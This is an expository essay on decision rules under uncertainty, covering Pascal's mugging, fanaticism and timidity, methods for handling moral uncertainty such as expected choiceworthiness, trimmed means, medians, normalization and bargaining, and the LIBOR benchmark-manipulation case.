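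The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the 2011 post, agreed with adjusting estimates but said that the right prior for extreme cases is neither normal nor log-normal. He considered the log-normal only a useful approximation even for health programmes, since some do harm and others save so much money that their cost-effectiveness has no upper limit. The blog post *Weird Curves* (2013) points out that uncertainty about a normal prior's standard deviation produces a distribution whose tails fall off far more slowly than a normal curve's, so such a prior limits extreme estimates less than it seems to.

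Readers also showed how much the result depends on the prior's spread. David Barry took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the top 5 percent of comparable charities. If the middle 95 percent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of 10, the figure is about $260.

Choosing the charity with the highest estimate adds to the problem. Suppose ten charities are all worthless and someone estimates each one's value with independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the best-looking charity will seem about 1.5 standard deviations better than nothing, or 2.5 if there are a hundred charities. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains this effect and recommends a Bayesian adjustment, but Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way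 Reductions* (2019) disputes that this solves the problem. The adjustment depends on having a good prior, and the most speculative charities have no track record from which to build one.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, extended the calculation to several models and again weighted each by the inverse of its variance. He later added that he had used medians because very heavy-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high means, though he thought the same qualitative points held for means. But a median ignores a 1 percent chance of 1000 however good the evidence for it, so using medians assumes much of what the model was supposed to show.

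Beckstead found a different problem. If one model gives a value of 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10 and another gives 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100, the formula returns 1,089, which is almost impossible under the second model. The formula treats the models as noisy measurements of the same quantity. If they are instead rival hypotheses with equal credence, the expected value is 5,500. The Bayesian calculation can therefore replace a cap only if we can say how the models relate to each other and how rare enormous values are.

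### Pascal's mugging

Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) describes an extreme case of this problem. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something worth far more the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the stranger raises the promised reward until handing over the wallet looks like a good deal even if the chance of getting the reward is tiny. Applying a fixed discount to the promise doesn't help, because the stranger can always name a larger number.

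Karnofsky wants to refuse the stranger, but he would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/*N* chance of saving *N* lives, however large *N* is. A cap based on robustness can treat these offers differently, but an upper limit on the value of outcomes can't, because the outcome is the same in both. For large enough *N*, such a limit would lead him to refuse even the reliable offer.

Such a limit is nevertheless one of the main proposals in philosophy. With *bounded utility*, additional goods add less and less value, and the total never exceeds a ceiling. Suppose *x* extra years of happy life have utility *x*/(*x* + 100). A hundred years then has half the maximum utility, and a million years has 99.99 percent of it. A stranger's promise with a one-in-a-billion chance of being kept has an expected utility of at most a billionth of the maximum.

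The other proposal is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a 1714 letter, and Bradley Monton defended it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton argues that maximizing expected value works well over many repetitions, but each of us lives only once and can't repeat an unlikely gamble often enough for a win to be likely.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the simple version of this proposal fails. Ten happy years can unfold in countless slightly different ways. If each counts as a separate outcome, all of them fall below the threshold, and an even chance of ten happy years becomes worthless. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by setting aside the best and worst outcomes up to a small probability at each end, averaging the rest, and using the extremes only to break ties.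 This is a trimmed mean over the possible outcomes of one option. The repaired rule still changes abruptly at the threshold, so creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating one with a probability just above it.

### The devil's trades

The paradox in their title concerns a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and every further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living past that night.

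The rules discussed so far stop at very different points.

| What the person maximizes | Trades accepted | Chance that the final ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years | all 50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |
| Expected years, ignoring probabilities below 1 in 100,000 | 11,507 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Median years | 692 | just over 50 percent |
| Expected utility, with utility *x*/(*x* + 100) | 5 | 99.5 percent |

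Ignoring small probabilities prevents the worst result, but the person still trades a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death. Lowering the threshold makes this worse, and raising it means ignoring risks that most people would want to take seriously. The bounded utility function gives the most sensible answer here, a 99.5 percent chance of 100,000 years of life.

Beckstead and Thomas use the example to show that every theory for comparing risky options has at least one of three unwelcome features:

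- *Recklessness*: for any certain payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some finite payoff is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better.
- *Timidity*: in some cases, no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight decrease in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity*: one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, yet the first is not better than the third.

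The proof follows the devil's trades, starting from any certain payoff. If the theory is not timid, at every stage some larger payoff makes up for a slight loss of probability. A finite number of such trades can lower the probability from 1 to any positive number, however small. If betterness is transitive, the final long shot is better than the certain payoff, so the theory is reckless.

A fixed ceiling on value, the median and the trimmed mean are all timid. Cluster thinking is also timid if the evaluator adds up scores from 1 to 5, since no option can score more than 5 for importance. If the evaluator instead compares options in pairs and counts the perspectives on each side, cluster thinking can be non-transitive. Suppose three charities rank A, B, C from one perspective, B, C, A from another, and C, A, B from a third. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

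### What timidity and recklessness cost

Timidity can make a choice depend on things the chooser cannot affect. Suppose another galaxy may already contain many good lives, and nobody here can influence whether it does. One option would create a trillion times as many lives here as another, with a trillion times the probability. But the larger option succeeds only if the other galaxy is full of life, while the smaller one succeeds only if that galaxy is empty. If total value has a ceiling, a full galaxy can bring the world so close to it that the far larger option is no better.

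Donors can avoid this by capping the difference their own grant makes instead of the value of the whole world. Beckstead and Thomas mention this response and refer to objections to it. One difficulty is that the answer then depends on how people divide up their decisions. With a cap of 10 per grant, a single grant worth 1000 counts as 10, but the same grant split into a hundred grants worth 10 each counts as 1000.

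A ceiling can also make people strangely cautious. Suppose a fair coin gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ years is close to the ceiling, someone would refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if it meant one more second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas find ceilings on badness even harder to accept, since further years of suffering don't seem to matter less and less.

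Recklessness also has problems. The St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its expected utility is infinite, so a reckless person values it more than any prize it can give, and would trade whatever they win for another play. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory allows a gamble like this unless it violates the even more basic principle that if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good.

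Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs. People in the far future who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible would keep spending almost everything on the search for it instead of building an excellent finite society. (Under some approaches to moral uncertainty, even a little credence in a reckless theory brings these problems along.)

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

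Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, as the least bad option. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson argues, without assuming that one should maximize expected value, that funding the research is better even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

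He first questions the intuition that this must be absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

His first positive argument uses a series of trades like the devil's. It relies on a principle he calls Minimal Trade-Offs: there is some fixed proportional loss of probability for which a large enough increase in the payoff always compensates. He grants that rejecting this principle might seem a minor drawback, as the person with bounded utility shows. After five trades, they refuse to lose another 0.1 percent of their probability in exchange for a million years, but they would accept a loss of 0.05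 percent. They are always willing to trade some probability for a larger payoff, but no fixed rate of loss stays acceptable to them forever.

A harder challenge is that multiplying every payoff by the same number does not seem like it should change which of two options is better. The utility function *x*/(*x* + 100) violates this principle. With it, an even chance of 3 years is better than 1 year for certain, but 1000 years for certain is better than an even chance of 3000. This looks like ordinary prudence for years of one's own life, but it is harder to defend for the lives of strangers, because the last thousand people a programme saves have as much to lose as the first. Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism who keep the scale principle end up with comparisons that are absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. He also raises the objection about remote events, using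 ancient Egypt instead of a distant galaxy.

Wilkinson replies that Monton's point that we live only once has less force in ethics. Many people make moral decisions, so long shots that rarely succeed for one person can succeed across the whole group. This works when the bets are independent. If a thousand donors fund the same speculative programme because of the same world model, they have in effect made one bet, and they all lose if the model is wrong.

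These arguments all take the probabilities as given, whereas Karnofsky's cap is a response to doubt about them. Beckstead and Thomas themselves suggest that people may recoil from long shots because in real life they would suspect a trick or faulty evidence. Ord made the related point that the 2011 post gives good reasons against using raw estimates, but none against maximizing a properly calculated expected value. One can therefore agree with Wilkinson about known probabilities and still refuse the mugger. Karnofsky comes close to this position, since he is willing to pay for a reliable 10/*N* chance of saving *N* lives, however large *N* is.

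This defence covers only caps that loosen as the evidence improves. A fixed ceiling on value remains even when the probabilities are known, and the objections to timidity then apply in full. Sandboxing loosens in principle. But while a lottery's organizer can establish a one-in-a-billion chance from the way the draw works, nobody can run trials of space colonization, and the evidence for a speculative cause may stay weak even if the cause really is 100,000 times as important. A donor who sandboxes it would then keep treating it as if it were 10 times as important.

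## Choosing between actions when moral theories disagree

A donor who knows exactly what each charity achieves may still not know which one to support if they are unsure how a hen's suffering compares with a child's illness. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*. The components being combined are now moral theories, which, unlike forecasts of malaria deaths, make no predictions that later data could check.

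The most prominent proposal treats moral theories like any other hypotheses. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) define an action's *choiceworthiness* according to a theory as the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. At least when the theories' values are comparable, they recommend *maximizing expected choiceworthiness*, which means choosing the action with the highest credence-weighted average choiceworthiness across the theories. Because it relies on this average, the rule is open to fanaticism.

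### A robot in a burning building

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate the problem with a small firefighting robot. It reaches a smoke-filled hallway five minutes before the human firefighters can and has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The room on the right is on fire, and a collapsed person inside will die unless the robot holds back the flames. Four people live behind the shut door on the left, and the robot estimates a 50 percent chance that they are at home.

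Under a utilitarian theory, the robot should go left because saving an expected two people is better than saving one. Under a deontological theory, it has a near-absolute duty to rescue the person who is clearly in danger. Both options score badly under both theories, but on very different scales.

| | Utilitarian theory (credence 99%) | Deontological theory (credence 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 |
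| Right room | −2 | −1,000 |

The expected choiceworthiness of each room is

$$\text{left: } 0.99(-1)+0.01(-10{,}000)=-100.99$$

$$\text{right: } 0.99(-2)+0.01(-1{,}000)=-11.98$$

The robot goes right, so the theory with 1 percent credence determines its choice. The robot would go left only if that credence were below one in 9,001.

Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives, a trimmed mean and a weighted median. The trimmed mean sorts the theories by the value they give an action, drops theories from the bottom as long as their total credence stays within a limit *k*, does the same at the top, and averages the rest. With *k* at 10 percent, the deontological theory drops out for both rooms, which leaves −1 for the left and −2 for the right. (Their formula doesn't rescale the remaining credence to 100 percent, so strictly it gives −0.99 and −1.98.) The weighted median is the value with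 at most half of the credence above it and at most half below, which is also −1 for the left and −2 for the right. Under both rules the robot goes left. If it instead ignored credences and chose the room with the better worst-case value, it would go right, because −1,000 is better than −10,000.

Dropping whole theories can go wrong, as another example shows.

| | Theory A (10%) | Theory B (15%) | Theory C (75%) |
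|---|---|---|---|
| Action X | −98 | −99 | 1 |
| Action Y | −101 | −100 | 0 |

X is better than Y under every theory. But with a 10 percent limit, the trimmed mean drops theory A when scoring Y, because A gives Y its lowest value and has little enough credence to fall within the limit. Theory B gives X its lowest value but has too much credence to drop, so all three theories count towards X's score. X then scores −23.9 and Y scores −15, or −16.7 after rescaling, so Y ranks higher. Dropping exactly 10 percent of the credence from each end, splitting a theory where necessary, corrects this. X then scores about −17.6 and Y about −18.8, so X ranks higher.

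### A formal definition of fanaticism

Szabo and colleagues also define fanaticism precisely. They call a group of theories *dominant* if the rule ranks the actions the same way with that group alone as with all the theories, but differently with only the remaining theories. A rule is *k-fanatical* if, for any starting set of theories and actions, one can add theories with total credence of at most *k* that become dominant. A rule that is *k*-fanatical for every *k* between 0 and one half is *Pascalian*, the most extreme kind.

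The words "whatever theories and actions one starts with" exclude tie-breakers. If two theories each have almost half the credence and favor different actions by equal amounts, it is reasonable for a third theory with 1 percent credence to determine the choice.

Expected choiceworthiness is provably Pascalian, and so is choosing by the worst-case value. The trimmed mean is fanatical only for credences above its limit *k*. The weighted median is not fanatical for any credence below one half.

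The proof for expected choiceworthiness constructs a new theory that alone determines how the actions rank. It gives the theory credence *k* and numbers the actions in any order that doesn't end with the current favourite. The theory assigns action number *i* the value *im*/*k*, where *m* is a positive number. Weighting by *k* adds *im* to the action's total, so each action gains *m* more than the one before it. Once *m* exceeds every difference between the old totals, the new totals rank the actions in numbered order, with the last one highest. A smaller *k* requires larger values, but the rule doesn't limit them.

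The same construction works against the trimmed mean if the new theory's credence is above *k*, because trimming then can't remove the whole theory. For smaller credences, a single counterexample shows that added theories cannot always change the ranking. Suppose the only original theory gives one action a value of 1 and another a value of 0. Any added theories with a total credence of at most *k* are dropped, so the original ranking stands. The proof for the median uses the same example. If the added theories have less than half of the credence, the original theory still has more than half, so the median is always its value.

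These proofs establish less than the phrase "not fanatical" suggests, because a rule counts as "not fanatical" if it resists takeover from one starting point. A more useful general property of the median is that it lies between any two numbers if theories with more than half of the credence place the action's value between them.

The drawback of using the median is that a theory with 51 percent credence determines the choice, however much is at stake according to the other theories. If the robot's credences were 51 and 49 percent, it would still go left. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that moderate trimming may be the best compromise.

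### Whether the theories share a scale

All these calculations assume that −10,000 on the deontological theory and −1 on the utilitarian theory are amounts of the same thing. Szabo and colleagues adopt this assumption from the expected-value approach. They take levels, differences and zero points to be comparable across theories, so the values can be rescaled only by multiplying every theory's values by the same positive number.

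Without that assumption, the deontological values could equally be −1 and −0.1, since the ranking and the ratio stay the same. The expected values would then be −1.00 for the left room and −1.98 for the right, and the robot would go left. When no theory has a majority, the trimmed mean and the median also depend on the shared scale, because they sort values from different theories.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that exchange rates between moral theories are arbitrary, because the theories typically don't specify how their values compare with those of their rivals. For instance, if a unit of average wellbeing counts for as much as a unit of total wellbeing, average utilitarianism has almost no influence in a world of billions of people. MacAskill and colleagues defend a universal scale of choiceworthiness that many theories share, but Gustafsson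 argues that this would only move the arbitrariness from exchange rates to credences. On such a scale, there would be one version of utilitarianism with ordinary stakes and another with stakes a million times higher. The two versions agree about every action, and the usual arguments for utilitarianism support both equally, so any division of credence between them is arbitrary.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, uses such amplified theories to argue against the expected-value rule. An amplified theory is as simple as the original and explains as much, so Baker argues that we can't know that every version with enormous stakes is false. By contrast, we can perhaps know that a stranger who promises vast rewards for a wallet is lying. Fanaticism would then be a more serious problem for moral uncertainty than for ordinary uncertainty about facts.

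MacAskill and colleagues accept that fanaticism is a serious problem. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie, but he has a small credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. That credence alone would make expected choiceworthiness forbid the lie. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, and with both credences, expected choiceworthiness can't rank the two options.

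Their main reply is that tiny chances of heaven or hell create the same difficulty for decisions under factual uncertainty, so a solution there will probably work here too. They also suggest that Doug should be unsure how to line up the two scales. He could assume that the theories agree about how bad lying is, instead of how good it is to save a life, which would make saving lives infinitely important on the utilitarian theory. If his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in the absolute ban, then under the rule he should lie. But this counters one infinite value with another, and a small credence still decides what Doug does.

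### Giving each theory an equal say

If two theories have no common scale, one can rescale them so that neither has an advantage. MacAskill and colleagues recommend doing this with *variance normalization*, and keep ordinary expected choiceworthiness for theories that are comparable. For each theory, one subtracts the average value of the options from each option's value, then divides by the standard deviation of the values. All theories then have the same spread, so only credence determines how much weight each one gets.

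In the robot example, the utilitarian values become +1 for the left room and −1 for the right, and the deontological values become −1 and +1. The weighted averages are 0.98 for the left and −0.98 for the right, so the robot goes left. The result would be the same if the original deontological values were a billion times larger.

An older proposal by the philosopher Ted Lockhart scales every theory so that the distance between its best and worst options is the same. MacAskill and colleagues show that this can let a theory with a tiny credence determine the choice. In their example, Sophie has 1 percent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 percent in a utilitarian theory whose values run from saving 10 billion lives down to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If Lockhart's method is applied to all possible choices, a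 lie on the first theory is as bad as those 10 billion lives of agony on the second. Under this method, Sophie shouldn't lie even if her credence in the ban is only 0.000001 percent. Variance normalization shrinks the ban's values because a theory that puts almost every option at one of two extremes has a large variance relative to its range.

Even with variance normalization, a theory with low credence can determine the choice when there are many options. With *n* equally weighted options, a theory can place one of them at most √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above the average, which it does by singling out that option. With two options that maximum is 1, so the theory with more credence always determines the choice. With 40,001 options it is 200. Suppose a theory with 99 percent credence rates about half of these options at +1 and the rest at −1, while a theory with 1 percent credence singles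 out one of the options rated −1. That option scores 0.01 × 200 − 0.99 = 1.01, and the best of the others scores 0.99, so the option favored by the 1 percent theory is chosen. This result requires a very long list of options, and raising the stakes under that theory wouldn't increase its influence.

Baker objects that normalization makes the expected-value rule insensitive to the stakes. He imagines someone with equal credence in two outlooks. According to Peter Singer's view, affluent people must give up a great deal to help strangers in need. According to Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, people should take it easy. Baker thinks this person should devote far more effort to helping strangers than to bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. But normalization gives the two outlooks equal influence, so a slightly higher credence in Dudeism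 would favour bowling.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that if the two theories' scales are truly incomparable, then the stakes are not higher on Singer's view, so the rule ignores no real difference in stakes. But anyone who shares Baker's intuition about bowling already believes the two can be roughly compared, and normalization discards that comparison.

Normalizing over many choices at once, instead of one at a time, recovers some sensitivity to how much each choice matters. A theory then has little effect on choices that hardly matter according to it and more effect on the few that matter most. But a theory's influence can also concentrate on a single option in the larger set, as in the example with 40,001 options.

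### Parliaments and bargains

Two other approaches model the choice as a negotiation between delegates who represent the theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) asks the decision-maker to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that the winner will be drawn by a lottery in which each option's chance equals its share of the votes, a method called proportional-chances voting. The option with the most votes actually wins, but because the delegates don't know this, even a large majority has a reason to compromise with a minority.

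In Newberry and Ord's example, a diner called Kira has 40 percent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10 percent that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20 percent that eating pork is forbidden. If she followed her most likely theory, she would order the pork pie. Linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50 percent. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose lentil curry, which has only a 30 percent chance of being permissible, but no delegate strongly objects to it.

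The parliament resists fanaticism because a theory can't gain delegates by rating every decision as enormously important. But a theory can still gain influence through the lottery, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose one delegate out of 100 plans to vote for an option that the other 99 value at −1,000,000. A 1 percent chance of that option lowers the expected value for each of them by 10,000, so they would concede a lot to change that one vote. The delegate's power comes from how bad the option is according to the other theories. Newberry and Ord would let common sense determine which options come to a vote, which may keep the worst ones out.

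Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt explored a more mathematical version, based on John Nash's theory of bargaining, without fully endorsing it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a variant in which each theory starts with a share of the person's resources equal to its credence. If the theories' representatives can't agree, each spends its own share as it likes. If they can, they choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains compared with that outcome.

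Suppose Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She can give fractions *f*, *c* and *m* of her savings to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. Her donation is worth 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* on the first theory and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* on the second. If the first theory's representative spends half the money on fertility treatment and the second's spends half on contraception, the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. If all the money goes to malaria nets, the result is worth 3 on both. This gives the highest possible product of gains, 9, so Jane should buy nets.

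Multiplying all the anti-natalist values by ten also multiplies the product for every possible agreement by ten, so nets remain the best choice. Expected choiceworthiness also favoured nets before the change, but it becomes −45*f* + 45*c* + 16.5*m*, and all the money goes to contraception. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard bargaining's *scale invariance* as a principled protection against fanaticism. It works like the separate budgets that Coefficient Giving uses. A donor with 1 percent credence in a religion that promises to save souls from hell would by default give 1 percent of the money to that cause, and promises of greater salvation wouldn't raise the share.

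For choices that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the shares of money with lottery tickets. The robot's utilitarian representative would have a 99 percent chance of deciding and the deontological one a 1 percent chance, and neither could offer the other anything. One version of the proposal runs the lottery, while another chooses the left room, the option most likely to win.

The representatives may find a compromise when one exists. In one example, flooding threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves every animal in it and drowns those in the other, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. On a theory that values all the animals equally, saving the giraffes is worth 10, saving the canaries 20 and blocking neither shaft 18. On a theory that values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe, the values are 10, 5 and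 9. With equal credence in the two theories, a lottery that gives each shaft an even chance of being blocked has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second, so both representatives prefer to block neither. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness leads to the same choice, since blocking neither averages 13.5 and saving the canaries 12.5. If blocking neither saved only 5 giraffes and 11 canaries, it would be worth 16 and 7.75. Both representatives would still prefer it to the lottery, but its average would be about 11.9, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness would mean saving the canaries.

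The stakes can also matter when the representatives negotiate over several decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who faces two independent choices and has equal credence in two theories. Suppose winning the first choice is worth 1 to the first theory's representative and 10 to the second's, and these values are reversed for the second choice. If the person settles each choice by a separate coin toss, each representative's expected value is 5.5. If the representatives trade, each wins the choice that matters more to it and gets 10.

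The result therefore depends on how many decisions go into one negotiation, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider any particular number arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a negotiation should cover the plans the person can decide on now. Newberry and Ord face the same dilemma, because separate votes can produce a series of decisions that is worse on every theory than another series, while a single vote on a lifetime of decisions would be too complex to work out.

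### Plans that are worse on every theory

Gustafsson shows that this problem affects a wide range of capped rules. In his main example, a person begins with equal credence in theories T1 and T2 and is about to read a new argument that will favour one of them. Suppose the argument will raise that theory's credence to 60 percent. If it favours T1, the person faces the following choice.

| | T1 (60%) | T2 (40%) |
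|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 |
| Down | 4 | 4 |

If the argument favours T2, the choice is the same with the two theories' values swapped. Under the weighted median, the person follows the theory with 60 percent credence and goes up in both cases. Variance normalization gives the same answer because, with only two options, the more credible theory determines the choice.

Now consider the plan of always going up before the argument arrives. If T1 is true, there is a 60 percent chance that the argument will favour T1, in which case going up is worth 5, and a 40 percent chance that it will favour T2, in which case going up is worth 1. The expected value is

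$$0.6\times 5+0.4\times 1=3.4 .$$

Always going down is worth 4. The calculation for T2 is identical. So the person can know in advance that their rule will make them follow the plan with the lower expected value, whichever theory is true. This doesn't require comparing one theory's values with the other's, so rejecting a shared scale doesn't answer the objection.

Gustafsson proves this for following the most credible theory, for choosing the option most likely to be right, and for several voting and normalization rules. Letting the representatives draw lottery tickets doesn't avoid the problem. If they go up with a probability of 60 percent each time, the expected value is 3.64 under both theories. A 10 percent trimmed mean passes this test because it doesn't drop a theory with 40 percent credence. The trimmed mean fails if the argument raises credence in one theory to 90 percent and going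 up is worth −10 instead of 1 under the other. Always going up then has an expected value of 3.5 under both theories.

It may seem odd for news about moral philosophy to determine which choice the person faces, so Gustafsson gives another version in which a separate coin toss determines the stakes. Going down is always worth 6. Going up is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the coin determines which. Always following the more credible theory has an expected value of 5.3 on both theories, less than the 6 from always going down.

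The person could also choose a plan at the start and stick to it. Before the person hears the argument, neither theory recommends always going up, so the person would never choose the bad plan. Gustafsson replies that this requires the person to ignore new moral evidence, and that there is no good reason to give the starting point special authority over later choices.

Expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate between the theories stays fixed. If the units are equal, going up has an expected value of 3.4 in each choice and the person goes down. Any other fixed rate, even an arbitrary one, also prevents the person from following a plan that is worse on every theory. Gustafsson concludes that the expected-value rule may still be the best approach for this reason, though he also raises the possibility that rationality requires certainty about morality. His objection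 is strongest for someone who will make many decisions while their moral views change, and weaker for a single decision when no new arguments are expected.

### Uncertainty about the cap

A person who is unsure about morality may also be unsure whether to use a cap. Baker argues that this second doubt could undermine the cap. His example is bounded utility, where the person converts each choiceworthiness value *x* into a utility of 100 tanh(*x*/100) and then maximizes expected utility. This utility is close to *x* when *x* is small but never exceeds 100.

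Suppose a moderate theory assigns one action a value of 10 and another a value of 5. A fanatical theory with a credence of 0.001 percent assigns the first action 5 and the second 1,000,000. The expected choiceworthiness is about 10 for the first action and 15 for the second, so the fanatical theory determines the choice. With bounded utility, the figures are 9.97 and 5.00, and the first action ranks higher.

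A known drawback of this cap is that it ignores differences in stakes above 100. If the stakes are 100,000 under a theory with 49 percent credence and 10,000 under a theory with 51 percent, the cap reduces both to 100, and the choice follows the second theory because it has higher credence. Baker thinks the choice should follow the first theory.

Suppose the person isn't sure whether to use the uncapped or the capped rule. They could treat the two rules as rival hypotheses and weight each rule's totals by their credence in it. The table shows how little credence in the uncapped rule is enough to make them choose the second action.

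| Value of the second action on the fanatical theory | Its expected choiceworthiness | Credence in the uncapped rule needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15 | about 50% |
| 1 billion | 10,005 | about 0.05% |
| 1 trillion | about 10 million | about 0.00005% |

The capped totals barely change as the claimed stakes rise, while the uncapped totals grow without limit. So for any positive credence in the uncapped rule, some finite claim is large enough for that rule to determine the choice. If the claim is infinite, any positive credence is enough. A ceiling at the lower level therefore doesn't limit the influence of large claims if the person then takes an uncapped average of the rules.

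The argument depends on that last average. If the person instead uses a weighted median over the two rules and has 90 percent credence in the capped one, they will choose the first action no matter how large the claim is. Someone who already accepts a cap has no obvious reason to drop it when choosing between rules. But this defence won't persuade anyone who doubts caps in general, because it uses one cap to defend another. Baker draws no practical conclusion from his tables, because there is no accepted theory of how to handle this kind of uncertainty. He argues only that defenders of the bounded rule need a reason to disregard the rule under which far more is at stake.

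The comparison also requires a common scale for the two rules. Multiplying every utility in the bounded rule by a million changes none of its recommendations, but would make its totals far larger than those in the first row of the table. For any fixed multiplier, the fanatical theory could still outweigh those totals by assigning a large enough value. Blocking the argument completely requires either denying that the two rules' totals are comparable or normalizing them, which gives up stakes-sensitivity at the higher level too.

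Baker suggests another way out, which he calls hard externalism about decision theory. On this view, people should follow the correct decision theory whether or not they know what it is, and there is no further rule for those who are unsure. If the correct theory has a cap, a small credence in the uncapped rule does not affect what they should do. But the same reasoning seems to apply to morality, so people should follow the true moral theory and would need no rule for combining several. Someone who wants to keep both moral uncertainty and the cap has to explain why doubts about right and wrong should affect a decision when doubts about decision theory should not.

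## LIBOR: a trimmed average that banks tried to move

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a family of daily interest rates meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. Unlike the components in most of the cases so far, the banks that supplied the numbers had a reason to respond to the rule that combined them, because they could make money from the result. Contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on LIBOR by 2012, according to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), an official inquiry led by the regulator Martin Wheatley. They ranged from mortgages to interest-rate swaps, in which one side usually pays a fixed rate and the other a variable one.

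### How the panel set the rate

Shortly after 11 a.m. on each London business day, every bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow if it asked other banks for offers and accepted one. A bank did not need to have borrowed at that rate, and for some currencies and loan periods banks made very few such loans.

Each currency had its own panel of banks. Until February 2011 the dollar panel had 16 banks, and the rate was a trimmed mean that dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions, a quarter at each end, and averaged the middle eight (Financial Services Authority, *Final Notice* to Barclays, 2012). Euribor, the equivalent rate for the euro, had a panel of at least 40 banks and dropped 15 percent at each end. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) describes a common belief that trimming made it impossible for a single bank to move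 either rate.

### What regulators and courts found

In June 2012 the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, fined Barclays £59.5 million. The bank's derivatives traders knew every day how much they would gain or lose if LIBOR or Euribor moved by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). Between January 2005 and July 2008, the staff who prepared Barclays' submissions repeatedly took the traders' requests into account. The regulator counted at least 173 requests about dollar LIBOR, 58 about Euribor and 26 about yen LIBOR (Mortgage Solutions, 2012).

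Some requests came from traders at other banks. Barclays also tried to influence other banks' submissions, mainly for Euribor. The Financial Services Authority held that acting in concert materially increased the risk of manipulation. It concluded that the conduct put the published rates at risk of manipulation, which is a weaker claim than saying they moved by any particular amount.

The criminal cases against individual traders have largely collapsed. Juries convicted Tom Hayes, formerly of UBS and Citigroup, in 2015 and Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, in 2019, both of conspiracy to defraud. The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025). The judge at Hayes's trial had told the jury that a submission influenced by commercial advantage could not, as a matter of law, be a genuine or honest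 answer to the LIBOR question. The Supreme Court held that it was for the jury to decide, as a question of fact, whether a submission reflected the submitter's real opinion. Palombo's trial involved the same basic error.

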